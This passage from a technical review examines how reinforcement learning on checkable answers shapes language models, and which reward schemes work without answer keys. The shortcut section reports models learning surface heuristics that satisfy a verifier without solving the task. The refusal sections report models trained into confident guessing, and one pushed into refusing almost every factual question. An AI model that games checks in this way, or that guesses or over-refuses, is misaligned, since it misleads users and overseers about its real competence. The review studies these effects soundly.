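Even so, choosing well requires some judgement about quality, and the benchmark gains suggest that part of that judgement carries over to writing. Multiple choice is therefore a useful supplement, but a model trained only to choose gets no direct practice at building an argument or a representation of a situation.

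### Problems that give no signal

A problem in the dataset can still have no effect, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. *Taming the Thinker* (2026) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups. If each of G rollouts passes the check with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 99 per cent if each rollout succeeds with probability 0.5, 34 per cent if that probability is 0.05 and 8 per cent if it is 0.01.

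Here p is the chance of passing the check, which can differ from the chance of being right. If the answer key for the workshop problem says 21, the better answer "21 if fractions are possible, 20 if not" may fail every time. Ma and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a rule-based checker rejected 4.9 N·m because the key said 4.9 J, although the two units are equivalent in that problem. They trained a small model to accept correct answers written in an unexpected form, but it still needs a short reference answer.

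Many builders run this test in advance and delete the problems that fail it. Ma and colleagues removed questions on which eight sampled solutions were all wrong or all right. Sun and colleagues did the same, and described the problems on which no solution passed as either too hard or unverifiable. The pass rate alone can't distinguish the two. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) set only an upper limit, keeping problems with fewer than six correct solutions out of eight. This limit, along with rules excluding proofs and answers in unstable formats, reduced about 20,000 problems to 4,325.

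The number of useful problems also shrinks as a model improves. Lu and colleagues found that only about a quarter of 136,000 training problems still produced mixed groups for a heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes giving rare correct answers more weight, which helps with hard problems but not when the check never accepts a correct answer.

In label-free training, a correct answer may be among the candidates and still lose the vote, for example when T3RL gives extra votes to a wrong answer that a program has confirmed.

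### How selection changes the mix

All these losses fit into one formula. Let x be a problem from the original pool, c(x) the chance that it survives every stage and g(x) the average update it produces when it does. Then

average update = E[c(x)·g(x)]

where E is the average over the pool. If a type of problem has a 40 per cent chance of entering the dataset and then a 50 per cent chance of producing a mixed group, c(x) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

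Suppose a pool contains 70 standard problems and 30 that need everyday knowledge, a diagram, a proof or a choice of assumptions.

| | In the pool | Chance of admission | Expected in training | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 95% | 66.5 | 92% |
| Other | 30 | 20% | 6 | 8% |

The other problems make up 30 per cent of the pool but 6/72.5, or about 8 per cent, of training. To make them 30 per cent of training under the same rules, the builder would have to collect about 143 of them instead of 30.

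Even 8 per cent may be too generous, because the six surviving problems are probably more like standard problems than the dropped ones. A proof problem stays in if it converts neatly into a calculation, and an estimation problem stays in if most rollouts happen to make the same assumptions.

Collecting more problems with c(x) = 0 makes no difference to training. The model's skill at these problems can change only through transfer, the effect of updates from other problems. Transfer can be large, but the reward does not ensure that it improves the model's skill. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether it does.

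### When the wrong answer gets in

The opposite error is to admit a problem with a wrong pseudo-label because the wrong calculation runs without errors, as with the answer 10 to the plank problem. In the formula, c(x) can then be close to 1, but g(x) pushes the model towards the mistake, whereas deleting the problem would only have left the model without practice on it.

Agreement filters can favour problems that a model consistently gets wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 90 per cent of the time, three solutions will all give that answer 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If it gives the right answer to another problem 60 per cent of the time, three solutions will all be right only 22 per cent of the time. He, Liang and colleagues guard against this by comparing with the source's answer, where there is one. The Alice AI pipeline had no reference answers for most problems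 and kept those on which at least four of eight solutions agreed.

A reference answer isn't a complete safeguard either. Albalak and colleagues kept most problems only if at least one of dozens of model solutions matched the given answer, and they warn that a matching answer may still be a common mistake. In the Alice AI experiments, rejecting solutions that disagreed with the source's answer made the trained model worse. Many of the disagreements came from extraction errors, such as a condition missing from the problem.

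Loosening the rules excludes fewer problems but can let in more wrong labels. If the builder of the invented pool admitted 60 per cent of the other problems, 18 would get in instead of 6, and their share of training would rise from 8 to 21 per cent. But if a third of those 18 had wrong pseudo-labels, the model would be trained on six wrong answers, as many as the total number of these problems admitted under the stricter rules.

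## What models learn when only checkable problems are rewarded

Training that rewards only checkable problems could affect other skills in several ways. A skill that gets no practice may fall behind and need training of its own. Training on other problems may damage a skill, which then needs some continued practice while the model learns something else. A habit that earns rewards on checkable problems may cause mistakes elsewhere, and it will probably last until the reward changes.

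### Mathematics training and everyday requests

Comparing published models rarely shows how far mathematics training improves open-ended answers, because models trained on mathematics and models trained on conversation usually differ in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). In each main run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects from the WebInstruct collection, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier with reference answers or a reward model, which scores the whole response without a reference answer.

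The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate includes a correction for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
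| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

There is no row for chat with a verifier because chat requests have no reference answers.

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. Training on chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on mathematics did, though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On the AIME, training on mathematics with a verifier did slightly better, scoring 14.3 per cent against 11.7 per cent for chat training.

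On open-ended requests, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the win rate by 25.6 points, 45 per cent of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat with a reward model. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. Ma and colleagues' General-Reasoner model, which was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3.

Even 45 per cent probably overstates how much transfers. Qwen3-4B-Base had not learned to hold a conversation, and on a similar benchmark a quarter of its responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3 per cent after mathematics training. Learning to finish an answer would raise the win rate without improving the content. Yin and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its win rate only from 20.8 to 23.3 per cent, while training on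 chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1 per cent.

All the open-ended scores come from model judges. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the win rates fell to 8.9 for training on mathematics with a verifier and 21.9 for training on chat with a reward model. The order stayed the same, but a reward model and a judge may both give high scores to answers that people wouldn't prefer, which would favour the models trained with the reward model. The experiment shows that a skill without a suitable reward can lag far behind, but AlpacaEval doesn't test proofs, diagrams or estimates, where the lag could be larger or smaller.

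### The habit of always answering

A model that never practises refusing to answer can also come to refuse less often than it did before training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) gave four models 600 unanswerable word problems and counted how often each replied "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of them before reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models refused 1 per cent or less after training.

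The reward caused this. Every training problem had an answer, so a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as refusing, even when p is tiny.

In the original version of one altered problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version leaves out that the numbers begin with 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A program would confirm this answer, because the numbers from 27 to 44 add up to 639, and (639 − 37)/17 is 35 7/17.

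Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini produced them by removing a fact, making a condition vague or changing a problem in some other way. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and that it would solve an answerable one with probability a. Then

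average reward for answering = (1 − q)·a

average reward for refusing = q

and refusing pays if q > a/(1 + a). With a = 0.9, the model should refuse once q passes 47 per cent. With a = 0.2, it should refuse once q passes 17 per cent. If training contains no unanswerable problems, q is always 0 and refusing never pays.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 72 per cent, the same as after ordinary training, but it scored lower on GSM8K (85 per cent instead of 90) and on the AMC, another American competition (50 instead of 57). A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to refuse when 10 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable, and began to do so reliably only at 30 per cent.

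Training also increased refusals outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, rose from 9 to 99 per cent. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but they included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100 per cent. About 13 per cent of the problems that o3-mini altered were faulty, so training may also have rewarded the model for refusing some problems it could have solved.

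Later work changes the reward for refusing to answer. The main example, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), gives "I don't know" a reward of its own. If that reward is 0.3 and a correct answer earns 1, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 30 per cent. A moderate reward of this kind greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) criticises methods that only adjust the reward for confidence, because they include no explicit way to abstain and often leave the rate of invented answers high.

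*Abstain-R1* (2026) also adds unanswerable problems, but it rewards the model for explaining what is missing as well as for refusing. The explanation is a better test than a bare refusal, since refusing every problem doesn't identify the missing fact. This resembles the training by Tong and colleagues that rewarded asking for missing information. *Abstain-R1* treats ambiguous wording separately, so its method is not aimed at problems with two reasonable readings.

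Models can also come to refuse fewer questions without reinforcement learning. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared related models on factual questions. The calibration error in the last column is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The accuracy and calibration figures cover only questions that all the compared models of that size attempted.

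| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen models became far more willing to answer without becoming more accurate. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 was enough alone to produce this change, although R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning and the change may still stem from that training. By contrast, R1 attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3 but was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Attempting more questions is therefore not always a fault, but a score that counts only correct answers cannot show when it is.

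### Right answers by the wrong route

A model can also learn a shortcut to the number that the verifier checks. Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, using two tasks that each have a single best solution. In one, the model has to find the longest selection of rows in a numbered list, taken in order, whose values keep rising. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best selection is rows 3, 4 and 5, so the answer is 3, the number of rows selected. The reward depended only on this number.

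When Alam and Rastogi rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the correct number, it stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave just the answer. Its answers became more accurate, but it remained poor at naming the correct rows. When they rewarded the exact rows instead, its most common selection was right on about 40 per cent of problems, up from about 8 per cent. The model could therefore learn much more about the task than it had from the reward for the number.

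They also tried to predict the models' answers from simple features of each list, such as its length and how often the values rise. The features explained 74 per cent of the variation in the trained model's answers and none of the variation in the original model's. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the trained model relied on surface heuristics. The failure to name the rows is better evidence for this than the prediction result. Some of the features come from patience sorting, a procedure that finds the correct length, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly.

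The other task was to choose as many activities as possible from a timetable without overlap. The same kind of reward taught the model more than how many activities fit. The share of problems on which at least one of 256 attempts gave the exact schedule rose from 14 per cent before training to 64 per cent after. One possible reason is that a simple rule solves this task: keep taking the activity that finishes earliest among those that still fit. The number-list task has no equally simple rule.

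Even here, the written steps did not reliably show how the models reached their answers. Models trained on exact schedules often began by listing the activities in order of finishing time, the first step of the correct method. They sorted them correctly only about 2 per cent of the time, but their final schedules were right much more often. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting step, accuracy fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. After 30 updates of this training, switching the reward back to the correct number did not improve the model.

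### Skills that get worse

Training on mathematics can weaken a skill that a model gained in earlier training. When Yin and colleagues further trained their chat-trained model on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When they used questions on many subjects instead, it fell only to 60.4. The mathematics training did not lower the model's score on Arena-Hard, another open-ended benchmark.

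Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found a clearer loss in a model that works with images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone in some runs, and in others they mixed in general data, a method called replay. The table shows five of their nine tests. The last column gives results for their own method, which uses replay and also varies the weight given to each kind of training.

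| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | With replay and changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the described part of an image (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| Questions about science diagrams (AI2D) | 67.6 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Mathematics with images (MathVision) | 9.5 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Questions about blind people's photographs (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

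Training on reasoning alone improved seven of the nine scores, including the one for diagrams. The small drop in reading text was probably not caused by the absence of general data, because three of the variants with replay scored even lower. The only large loss was in marking parts of an image.

A program can check this skill by measuring how far the marked area overlaps the correct one, and Phan and colleagues used that overlap as a reward during replay. The skill therefore got worse because the training left it out, and putting it back prevented the loss. Plain replay, with equal weights throughout, kept the score at 65.2. For skills that no program can score, the researchers replayed ordinary text prediction on written examples, which needs no check.

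Their method gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating. The weight of objective k is proportional to e^(sₖ/5), where sₖ is the sum of one signal for improvement and one for fluctuation. In their run, sₖ settled at about 1.0 for answer format and about 1.3 for reasoning accuracy, so reasoning received only about 6 per cent more weight. This small difference may not explain why the method did better than plain replay.

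Phan and colleagues also compared published reasoning models with the models they came from and found that many scored lower on perception. Answer format may explain some of the lower scores. Vision-R1-7B, for example, scored 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score higher. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose training mixed several goals, scored close to the model it came from.

A model can even get worse at something its training rewards. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra. In one system, letters stand for the base-7 digits 0 to 6, and a model has to work out that three steps forward and 33 back come to 30 back, written `BACK(ec)`. All three families improved on most operations, but Llama and Gemma became noticeably worse at some they had already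 mastered, while Qwen had few such losses.

A model can get worse at one skill and still earn more reward, because the reward depends only on average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on one operation and 30 per cent on another. If training brings both to 80 per cent, the average rises from 60 to 80 despite the loss on the first. If the training set doesn't include a skill, getting worse at it doesn't lower the reward.

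### New abilities and lost solutions

The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that checkable training can extend what a model can do. Wang and colleagues tested the models, which had been trained only on single operations, on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight afterwards, and its success rate on those averaged about 60 per cent.

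The proposed explanation is that the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per step, it succeeds 0.7⁵ = 16.8 per cent of the time. Moderate improvement in each step can therefore turn a problem that looked impossible into one the model solves about one time in six. This suggests one way that training on checkable problems could help with long written arguments, provided that they consist of steps the model has practised. Choosing a sensible assumption for an estimate may not be such a step.

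Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds on 0.24 per cent of attempts has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, giving them up to 16,384 attempts per question and counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct.

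| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

After training, every model had more questions it could no longer solve than questions it could newly solve, even though single attempts generally became more accurate. On puzzles about counting legs, for example, an earlier ProRL model solved 28 per cent at the first attempt, up from 4 per cent before training. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 30 per cent, while the original model solved 40 per cent.

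Longer training can make the losses larger. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems it had gained fell from 13 to 5, while the number it had lost rose from 22 to 61.

A user who reads a single answer is still better off with the trained model. The lost solutions matter if something can pick the right attempt out of thousands, as Lean can in a search for proofs. They also matter for further training, which can't reinforce a solution the model never produces.

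Lucky guesses may account for some of the apparent losses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly find the right one within 8,192 attempts. More varied answers produce more lucky guesses, and Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers much less varied. They acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect the results when a model makes so many attempts.

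Training on mathematics does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K in two separate ways, with a verifiable reward and by imitation of written solutions. Imitation maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while the verifiable reward reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the reward-trained model solved more problems than the imitation-trained model with one attempt at each (40.8 against 36.0 per cent), but fewer with 256 (55.2 against 66.9). Imitation probably had an advantage because the written solutions could show the model methods it would not have found by itself.

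### How far to trust the scores

Both the gains and the losses depend on how researchers measure them. Tu and colleagues retested published reasoning models under the same conditions and compared 14 scores with the original reports. Eight published scores were higher than the new ones and six were lower. The largest difference was for Open-RS3-1.5B, whose score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7 per cent to 30.9. On an exam with 30 questions, changing only the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by three to five points, so small losses on such tests are as uncertain as small gains.

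Some gains may also come from memory. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80 per cent of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from the newer 2025 AIME. The AIME is also harder, so the comparison is imperfect, but a score of 58 per cent on incomplete problems strongly suggests that the model had seen many of them before. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger relative of the main model in Yin and colleagues' study, did equally well on the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Memory may therefore be one reason almost any kind of training improved the main model's MATH-500 score. The Llama model that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics with a verifier gained only about three points on MATH-500.

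Another objection is that careful training need not harm general skills. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 22,000 instructions, each with several requirements. Code checked requirements for length, format and keywords, and a language model judged the others, such as style. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, one model improved from 68.4 to 84.5 per cent and the other from 59.9 to 75.6.

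Peng and colleagues then compared the models before and after training on seven tests of other skills, including mathematics, reading and conversation. Of the 14 scores, 11 rose and three fell, none by more than 1.4 points. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow kind of task doesn't have to cause a general decline. But a model judged part of every response, so the training did not rely on program-checked answers alone. The tests also did not measure refusals or image skills, where other researchers found the largest losses.

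The evidence for neglect is fairly strong because Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with two sizes of Qwen model, a Llama model and two judges. The loss of refusals is large and has a clear cause. Evidence of damage is more mixed. Most skills improved in most of the experiments, and the losses depended on the model and on what else was in the training data. Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Companies often combine verifiable rewards with reward models, so their products may have fewer of these problems than a model trained on checkable answers alone.

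### Training without an answer key

Most of these results come from training with reference answers. Yin and colleagues' reward-model runs and Peng and colleagues' training did not use them, but both used a judge separate from the model being trained. None of the experiments used majority voting, so any conclusions about label-free training are inferences.

| Effect | Likely result with majority voting |
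|---|---|
| Little practice at open-ended answers | About the same, since voting also needs short answers |
| Loss of skills missing from the training data | Similar, since every update still changes shared parameters |
| Shortcuts to the final answer | Similar or worse, since a shortcut that most rollouts share wins the vote |
| Fewer different solutions | Probably worse, since voting also suppresses correct minority answers |
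| Fewer refusals | Uncertain, since "I don't know" can sometimes win the vote |

Training on majority votes is likely to lose correct solutions because, under the sharpening formula, voting makes a correct minority answer rarer, while a true answer key makes it more common. Wu and colleagues measured narrowing even though every reward favoured a correct answer. With voting, the model can also lose the solutions it needs to correct a wrong majority, and it risks the complete collapse that He and colleagues observed.

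Training by vote could make refusals more or less common. "I don't know" never earns a reward when every problem has an answer key, but in a vote it does if it is the most common response. Suppose 30 per cent of rollouts refuse an unanswerable problem and the rest invent many different values, each less common than the refusal. The refusal is rewarded, and with β = 1 in the sharpening formula, its share rises from 30 to 54 per cent in one round. But if 40 per cent invent the same convenient value, such as 5 points for each correct answer in a contest, that value is rewarded instead and refusals become rarer.

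Training on the same vote could also teach a model to give up on hard problems that do have an answer, because wrong answers to those also tend to differ from one another. If the software that collects the votes accepts only numbers, a refusal can't win.

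## Rewards for answers that no program can check

When software can't mark an answer or tell whether two answers match, training needs another source of reward. Researchers have used reward models for chat, graders for written proofs and multiple-choice versions of open questions. They have also tried scores based on a model's probabilities, the layout of its reasoning or another model's judgement.

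A reward can correct a mistake only if it scores the right answer higher even when the model is more likely to give the wrong one. The question of whether to walk or drive a short distance to wash a car is a convenient test, because most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. Newer models may have learned the answer, but the question can still serve as an example of any mistake that most models share.

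### The probability of a reference answer

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, keep the reference answer but do without a rule for comparing answers with it. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The algorithm then replaces that answer with the reference and reads off the probability pᵢ that the model gives to each of the reference's n tokens (words or pieces of words). The average is

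r = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The algorithm also computes r′, the same average with no reasoning before the reference. The reward is r − r′, or 0 if the difference is negative, so it measures how much the reasoning raised the probability of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "drive to the car wash". Without reasoning, the model might give "drive" a probability of 0.02 and each of the other four words 0.97, because they are easy to guess after "drive". Then r′ = 0.78. Reasoning only about the short distance hardly changes these probabilities, so the reward is about 0. Reasoning that mentions the car might raise "drive" to 0.90, which makes r = 0.96 and the reward 0.18. RLPR can detect the mistake only because someone has supplied the right answer.

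Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The improvement over rules probably comes from crediting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Human annotators marked responses to 50 general and 50 mathematical questions. Yu and colleagues then measured how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The rules scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on the general questions. A model trained to verify answers scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on the general questions. RLPR's probabilities scored higher than that verifier on both sets, even when a model with half a billion parameters produced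 them.

When Yu and colleagues replaced the average of the probabilities with the likelihood of the whole reference, a single improbable word could sharply lower the score, and accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 per cent.

Like any method that relies on an answer key, RLPR teaches the wrong thing when the reference is wrong or one-sided. A weakness specific to RLPR is that it discards the model's answer before computing the reward, so a rollout that reasons well and then states the wrong answer can still earn a high reward.

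### Grouping answers by meaning

EMPO, the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, needs no reference at all. It sorts the rollouts for a question into groups whose final answers mean the same, and then

reward for rollout i = rollouts in i's group / all rollouts

If six of eight rollouts recommend walking, in whatever words, and two recommend driving, EMPO rewards the six with 0.75 each and the two with 0.25 each. A majority vote would give them 1 and 0. Like many versions of GRPO, EMPO then subtracts the average reward of the eight rollouts and divides by the standard deviation, which would turn either set of rewards into +0.58 and −1.73. When there are only two distinct answers, EMPO therefore makes the same update as a majority vote, and here it pushes the model towards walking.

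Zhang and colleagues recognise that a model could become overconfident in wrong answers, so EMPO skips questions on which the rollouts agree too much or too little. It measures this by the entropy

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the share of rollouts in group c. For the six-to-two split, H = 0.56. If all eight rollouts recommend walking, H = 0 and EMPO skips the question. That prevents further harm, but the model goes on recommending walking.

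On five mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7 to 48.1, compared with 46.8 for training with reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, EMPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1 to 50.1, compared with 54.5 for training with reference answers. But without either kind of training, the model scored 46.8 when its prompt contained five worked examples. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer.

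A method for agents that search for documents adds outside evidence to the groups. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, give each group a weight proportional to

m · e^(η·s)

where m is the group's share of the rollouts, s is how strongly the retrieved documents support its answer, and η sets the influence of the evidence. In the six-to-two split, driving overtakes walking if its support is higher by more than (ln 3)/η, or 1.1/η. On seven benchmarks of questions that require searching, this approached the results of training with true answers. It would probably help little with the car wash, because hardly any document mentions that a car has to be present to be washed.

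### Likelihood under a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the reward from a different model, usually from another company. This second model doesn't change during training. It reads the question and the response, and the reward for each token is

reward = log q(token | question and response so far)

where q is the second model's probability. If someone asks for the French for "good evening", a second model that knows French will find "bonsoir" more likely than "bonjour", so "bonsoir" earns more. The method works on text of any kind because it never has to extract or match an answer.

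Gorbett and Shirazi trained six small models from four families and compared each with its earlier version on the AlpacaEval 2 requests. The trained versions won 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons under two judge models, with ties counting as half a win. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they also varied the second model.

| Second model | Wins against the untrained version |
|---|---|
| A model with random parameters | 55.8% |
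| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| The best model from another family | 70.0% |

A better second model helps, but Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 13 of the possible 20 points above an even split by scoring its own text, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require an independent model.

According to the paper's abstract, the signal "cannot be gamed through self-consistency". This is correct in the narrow sense that the trained model can't raise its reward just by giving the same answer every time, because the second model scores each response separately. But the trained model can still raise its reward by giving the answer that the second model would give, which is wrong if both models make the same mistake.

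Li and colleagues computed log p(walk) − log p(drive) for the car wash question in seven open models, with the car wash 100 metres away. In six models the difference was positive for all six wordings of the question, with averages between 2.2 and 13.8. Only the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, by 2.4. For a one-word answer, the difference equals the extra reward "walk" would earn over "drive" if a given model were used as the second model. Training with any of the six models that favoured walking as the second model would therefore strengthen the mistake in a model that already recommends walking, and could introduce it in one that recommends driving.

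Longer responses might do better than this suggests. Once a response has stated that the car needs to be there, "drive" becomes much more predictable, even to a model that would otherwise have recommended walking. But the sentence about the car may itself be unexpected and lose some reward. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct, and that long training could shift a model's style towards the second model's.

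### How often models share mistakes

Choosing a second model from another company doesn't make its errors independent of the first model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

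Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among models acting as judges. Each judge saw two responses and had to pick the better one. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known labels. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these may be cases where the label was wrong and the judges were right, but labelling mistakes would have to be very common to explain all of it.

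Weaker judges make more errors, but their errors tend to differ from those of the leading models. The correlation between the errors of one leading model and those of a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A vote among just the three models from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent. In Cross-Model Entropy, a weaker second model might therefore disagree more often with a mistake that a stronger one would share, but it would also give a poorer signal everywhere else.

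### The structure of the reasoning

SARL, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignores the answer and rewards the way a model organises its reasoning. Software splits the reasoning into steps and groups steps that are similar, such as calculations or checks. It then links two groups whenever a step from one comes directly after a step from the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often the neighbours of a group also link to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. The idea comes from research that found tightly clustered graphs with short paths more often in successful reasoning.

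Suppose the reasoning moves through four groups and never returns to an earlier one. No group's neighbours link to each other, so C = 0. The average path length is L = 1.67, and the reward is 0.38. If the reasoning goes through three groups and returns to the first, then C = 1, L = 1 and the reward is 1, the highest possible.

A response to the car-wash question could compare distances, calculate times, check the cost of fuel, return to the distance and recommend walking. If the software sorts these steps into three groups, the response gets a reward of 1. A response that notes that the car has to be at the car wash, then recommends driving in the next step, gets about 0.5. SARL can't detect that walking is the wrong answer, and here it would give the longer, wrong response a higher reward.

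The measured results are nevertheless good. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% |
| True answers | 71.7% |
| Majority vote | 71.1% |
| EMPO | 71.5% |
| SARL | 72.2% |

Four very different rewards gave almost the same gain, which suggests a common cause. Before training, the model's responses to the 2025 AIME averaged 7,728 tokens, close to Wang and colleagues' training limit of 8,192. If the tests had the same limit, many responses would have stopped before reaching an answer. All four rewards made responses shorter, which could explain much of the improvement. With Llama-3.2-3B, whose responses don't have a separate block of reasoning, SARL raised the average from 18.7 to 20.7 per cent, while training with true answers raised it to 23.3.

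Structure does carry some information about correctness. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each AIME problem and selected the one with the highest structure score. For the untrained model, this raised accuracy from 23 to 50 per cent, the highest possible with those responses. Part of this gain may again come from selecting finished responses, if unfinished ones had poor structure scores. For the trained model, accuracy levelled off at 60 per cent after about 64 responses, although the structure scores of the selected responses kept rising. Selecting a correct response whenever there was one would have given 80 per cent.

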